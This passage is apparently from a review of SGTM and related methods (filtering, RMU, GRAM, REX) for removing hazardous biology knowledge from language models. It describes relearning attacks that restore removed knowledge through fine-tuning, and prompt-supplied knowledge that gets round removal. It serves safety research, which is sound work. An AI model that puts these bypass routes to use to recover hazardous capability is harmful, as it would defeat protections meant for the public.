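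Both filters remove whole articles, which may make filtering look worse than it needs to. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens of medical text instead. They report the same loss of medical ability with less damage to harmless abilities, and say that filtering works despite noisy labels if there is enough pretraining. For their largest models, filtering slowed learning of the target 7,000-fold. SGTM's 99% penalty amounts to a factor of 100, though the two figures come from different models, data and targets. A filter that removed only the biological sentences from a medical article could narrow SGTM's advantage on related subjects, but Shilov and colleagues did not test one.

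### How much biology there was to remove

A developer might want one training run to produce both a full model for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues checked whether SGTM does this by testing the model before deleting anything.

| Version of SGTM | Biology penalty before deletion | Biology penalty after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full masking, 64 neurons per layer | 85% | 99% |
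| Looser masking, 256 neurons per layer | 30% | 88% |

The version with the best removal results had hardly learned biology before the deletion. Biology articles could train only 1.7% of its weights, which was evidently too few to learn the subject. Most of the gap in biology between this version and the ordinary model therefore existed before anything was deleted. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model without biology, but it weakens the idea that SGTM stores the subject in one place and then removes it.

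In the looser version, biology text also trained the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the second matrix of each MLP. The model learned biology much better, and before deletion it did nearly as well as the ordinary model on everything else. But after deletion, it kept more biology than a filtered model would. Shilov and colleagues describe these as early findings and leave the search for a better compromise to future work.

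### Relearning

To test whether the biology knowledge was gone or only suppressed, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model's biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology. To represent unlearning after training, they applied RMU to the finished ordinary model.

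| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Restoring biology to the SGTM model took seven times as many training steps as restoring it to the RMU model. That ratio depends on how well RMU was tuned, and the paper lists only one set of settings for it. RMU was also the only method of its kind tested. The comparison with filtering is more informative. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of text, about two thirds of all the biology in the training data, to restore biology to the SGTM model. Teaching biology to a model that had never trained on it or related subjects took the same amount.

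But SGTM also had worse general knowledge than the filtered models after training, and a weaker model might be slower to learn anything. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched SGTM's loss on general text. This time, SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weak-filter model and stayed ahead of the strict-filter model for only about the first 100 steps.

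In that second test, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weak filter's, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM may have erased some of the biology only superficially. This fits the suspicion that part of the 99% was damage that a little training could repair. The rest was about as hard to restore as knowledge missing from a filtered model.

### Reruns and larger models

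*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it uses SGTM for another purpose. The researchers rebuilt the Wikipedia experiment with the same model size and the same dedicated heads and neurons. They trained six models, applying SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. But they never deleted the dedicated weights, so they did not test the removal. Wybitul also helped develop the original gradient routing.

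Wybitul and colleagues' results do support the claim that SGTM separates biology from other subjects. The more SGTM a model had received, the further apart its final-layer activations were for biology and for other text, with the largest increase between 40% and 60% SGTM. Activations for medicine, chemistry and earth science also moved away from those for unrelated subjects, about a quarter to a third as far as biology's did. The researchers suspect that absorption caused this, because articles on those three subjects contain unlabelled biology.

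The researchers then applied three unlearning methods that did not use any information about the dedicated weights. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most separated models degraded about a quarter as much on the retain set as the ordinary model did for the same rise in biology loss. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the ordinary model degraded only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error bars overlapped.

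Wybitul and colleagues present this as evidence about shared representations, but note that their training may have changed other properties too. One of these could be how much biology the model knew. If their fully masked model resembled Shilov and colleagues' default one, it started out knowing much less biology, so an equal rise in loss may not mean equal forgetting.

The larger runs come from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which tested a successor method called GRAM on models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. This isn't an independent check either, since two of the SGTM researchers took part. GRAM adds a small group of neurons to each MLP for every subject the developer may want to switch off. Text about a subject always updates that subject's group, and in the main experiment it also updated the shared weights half the time, so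 the masking is looser than in SGTM. Each group has its own optimizer, an idea taken from SGTM, presumably so that momentum and weight decay don't change weights that should stay fixed.

The main GRAM model had 800 million weights and trained on web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, removing a group of neurons had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. A simpler approach also had about the same effect. It filters the data first, then teaches each subject through a low-rank adapter that the developer can detach.

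Once Roland and colleagues withheld half of the labels, GRAM removed the subjects more completely than filtering or the adapters did. It predicted them only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering and for the adapters. SGTM's main claim, that routing withstands missing labels better than filtering does, therefore also holds in a larger model with more realistic data. Like the test with the Spanish stories, this one doesn't show what happens when labeling errors follow a pattern, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question.

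The gap between that 60% and SGTM's 1% on biology may make GRAM look weaker than it is, because the subjects were much rarer in GRAM's training data and general text teaches much of what a model needs to predict a scientific paper. In the tests across model sizes, Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, both before and after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of each. This fine-tuning is a much weaker attack than the one on SGTM, which used about as much biology text every two steps. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They caution that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

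### From loss to ability

Shilov and colleagues measured loss because models of this size can't give meaningful results on WMDP. Loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a biology article are ordinary English. They checked the distribution and found moderately higher losses across many tokens rather than extreme losses on a few, which makes broad forgetting more likely. This doesn't show whether a larger model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure, which may depend on a few facts and a good deal of reasoning. GRAM has the same limitation. Anthropic, which collaborated on it, notes that the evaluations cover only next-token prediction and that none of its Claude models uses the method.

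The first question-answering scores come from an adaptation of SGTM to finished models. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, tries to move hazardous knowledge that is already in the model:

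1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does. Add copies of them to the model, and scale down the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms teach the router to send each kind of text the right way.
3. Delete the copies, then run a light round of RMU to clean up what remains in the original weights.

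On the 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, deleting the added experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised accuracy on the biology questions from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2%.

These numbers come much closer to testing dangerous knowledge than a loss on Wikipedia does. They also come from a different team and from models over a hundred times as large as SGTM's. But the procedure was different too, and it included a clean-up with RMU, so the results can't be attributed to masking alone. Jin and colleagues also say that some of the knowledge stays in weights that their masked training doesn't change.

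The fine-tuning result depends on who does the fine-tuning. In the pipeline that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer puts the added experts back and fine-tunes the full model, so the experts can absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, then deletes them again before release. If the 42.8% comes from that pipeline, it is weak evidence of what would happen if someone downloaded the public model and fine-tuned it without the experts. In Shilov and colleagues' relearning test, the attacker had only the model left after deletion.

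### Knowledge from the prompt and from related subjects

Deleting weights doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. For example, someone can paste a virology textbook into the prompt and ask questions about it. Models trained on filtered data have this weakness. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it, and they see the method as one layer of defence among several.

In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues argue that removal is still useful here because a company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor prompts for hazardous material, and because an attacker who must supply millions of tokens of background has more work to do than one who can just ask. The first reason fails once the weights are public, because nobody then monitors the prompts. The second depends on how much background the task needs, since supplying a single missing page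 takes almost no effort.

A model may also infer some of the missing facts from what it retains. SGTM's 38% penalty on related subjects means that it performed as well on medicine, chemistry and earth science as an ordinary model 62% of the way through training. Preserving these subjects is one of the method's advantages over the strict filter, but it also leaves the model with material from which to infer biology. The experiments can't show how far such inference would go, because a model with 254 million weights can do little reasoning. Anthropic warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or routing to separate them cleanly.
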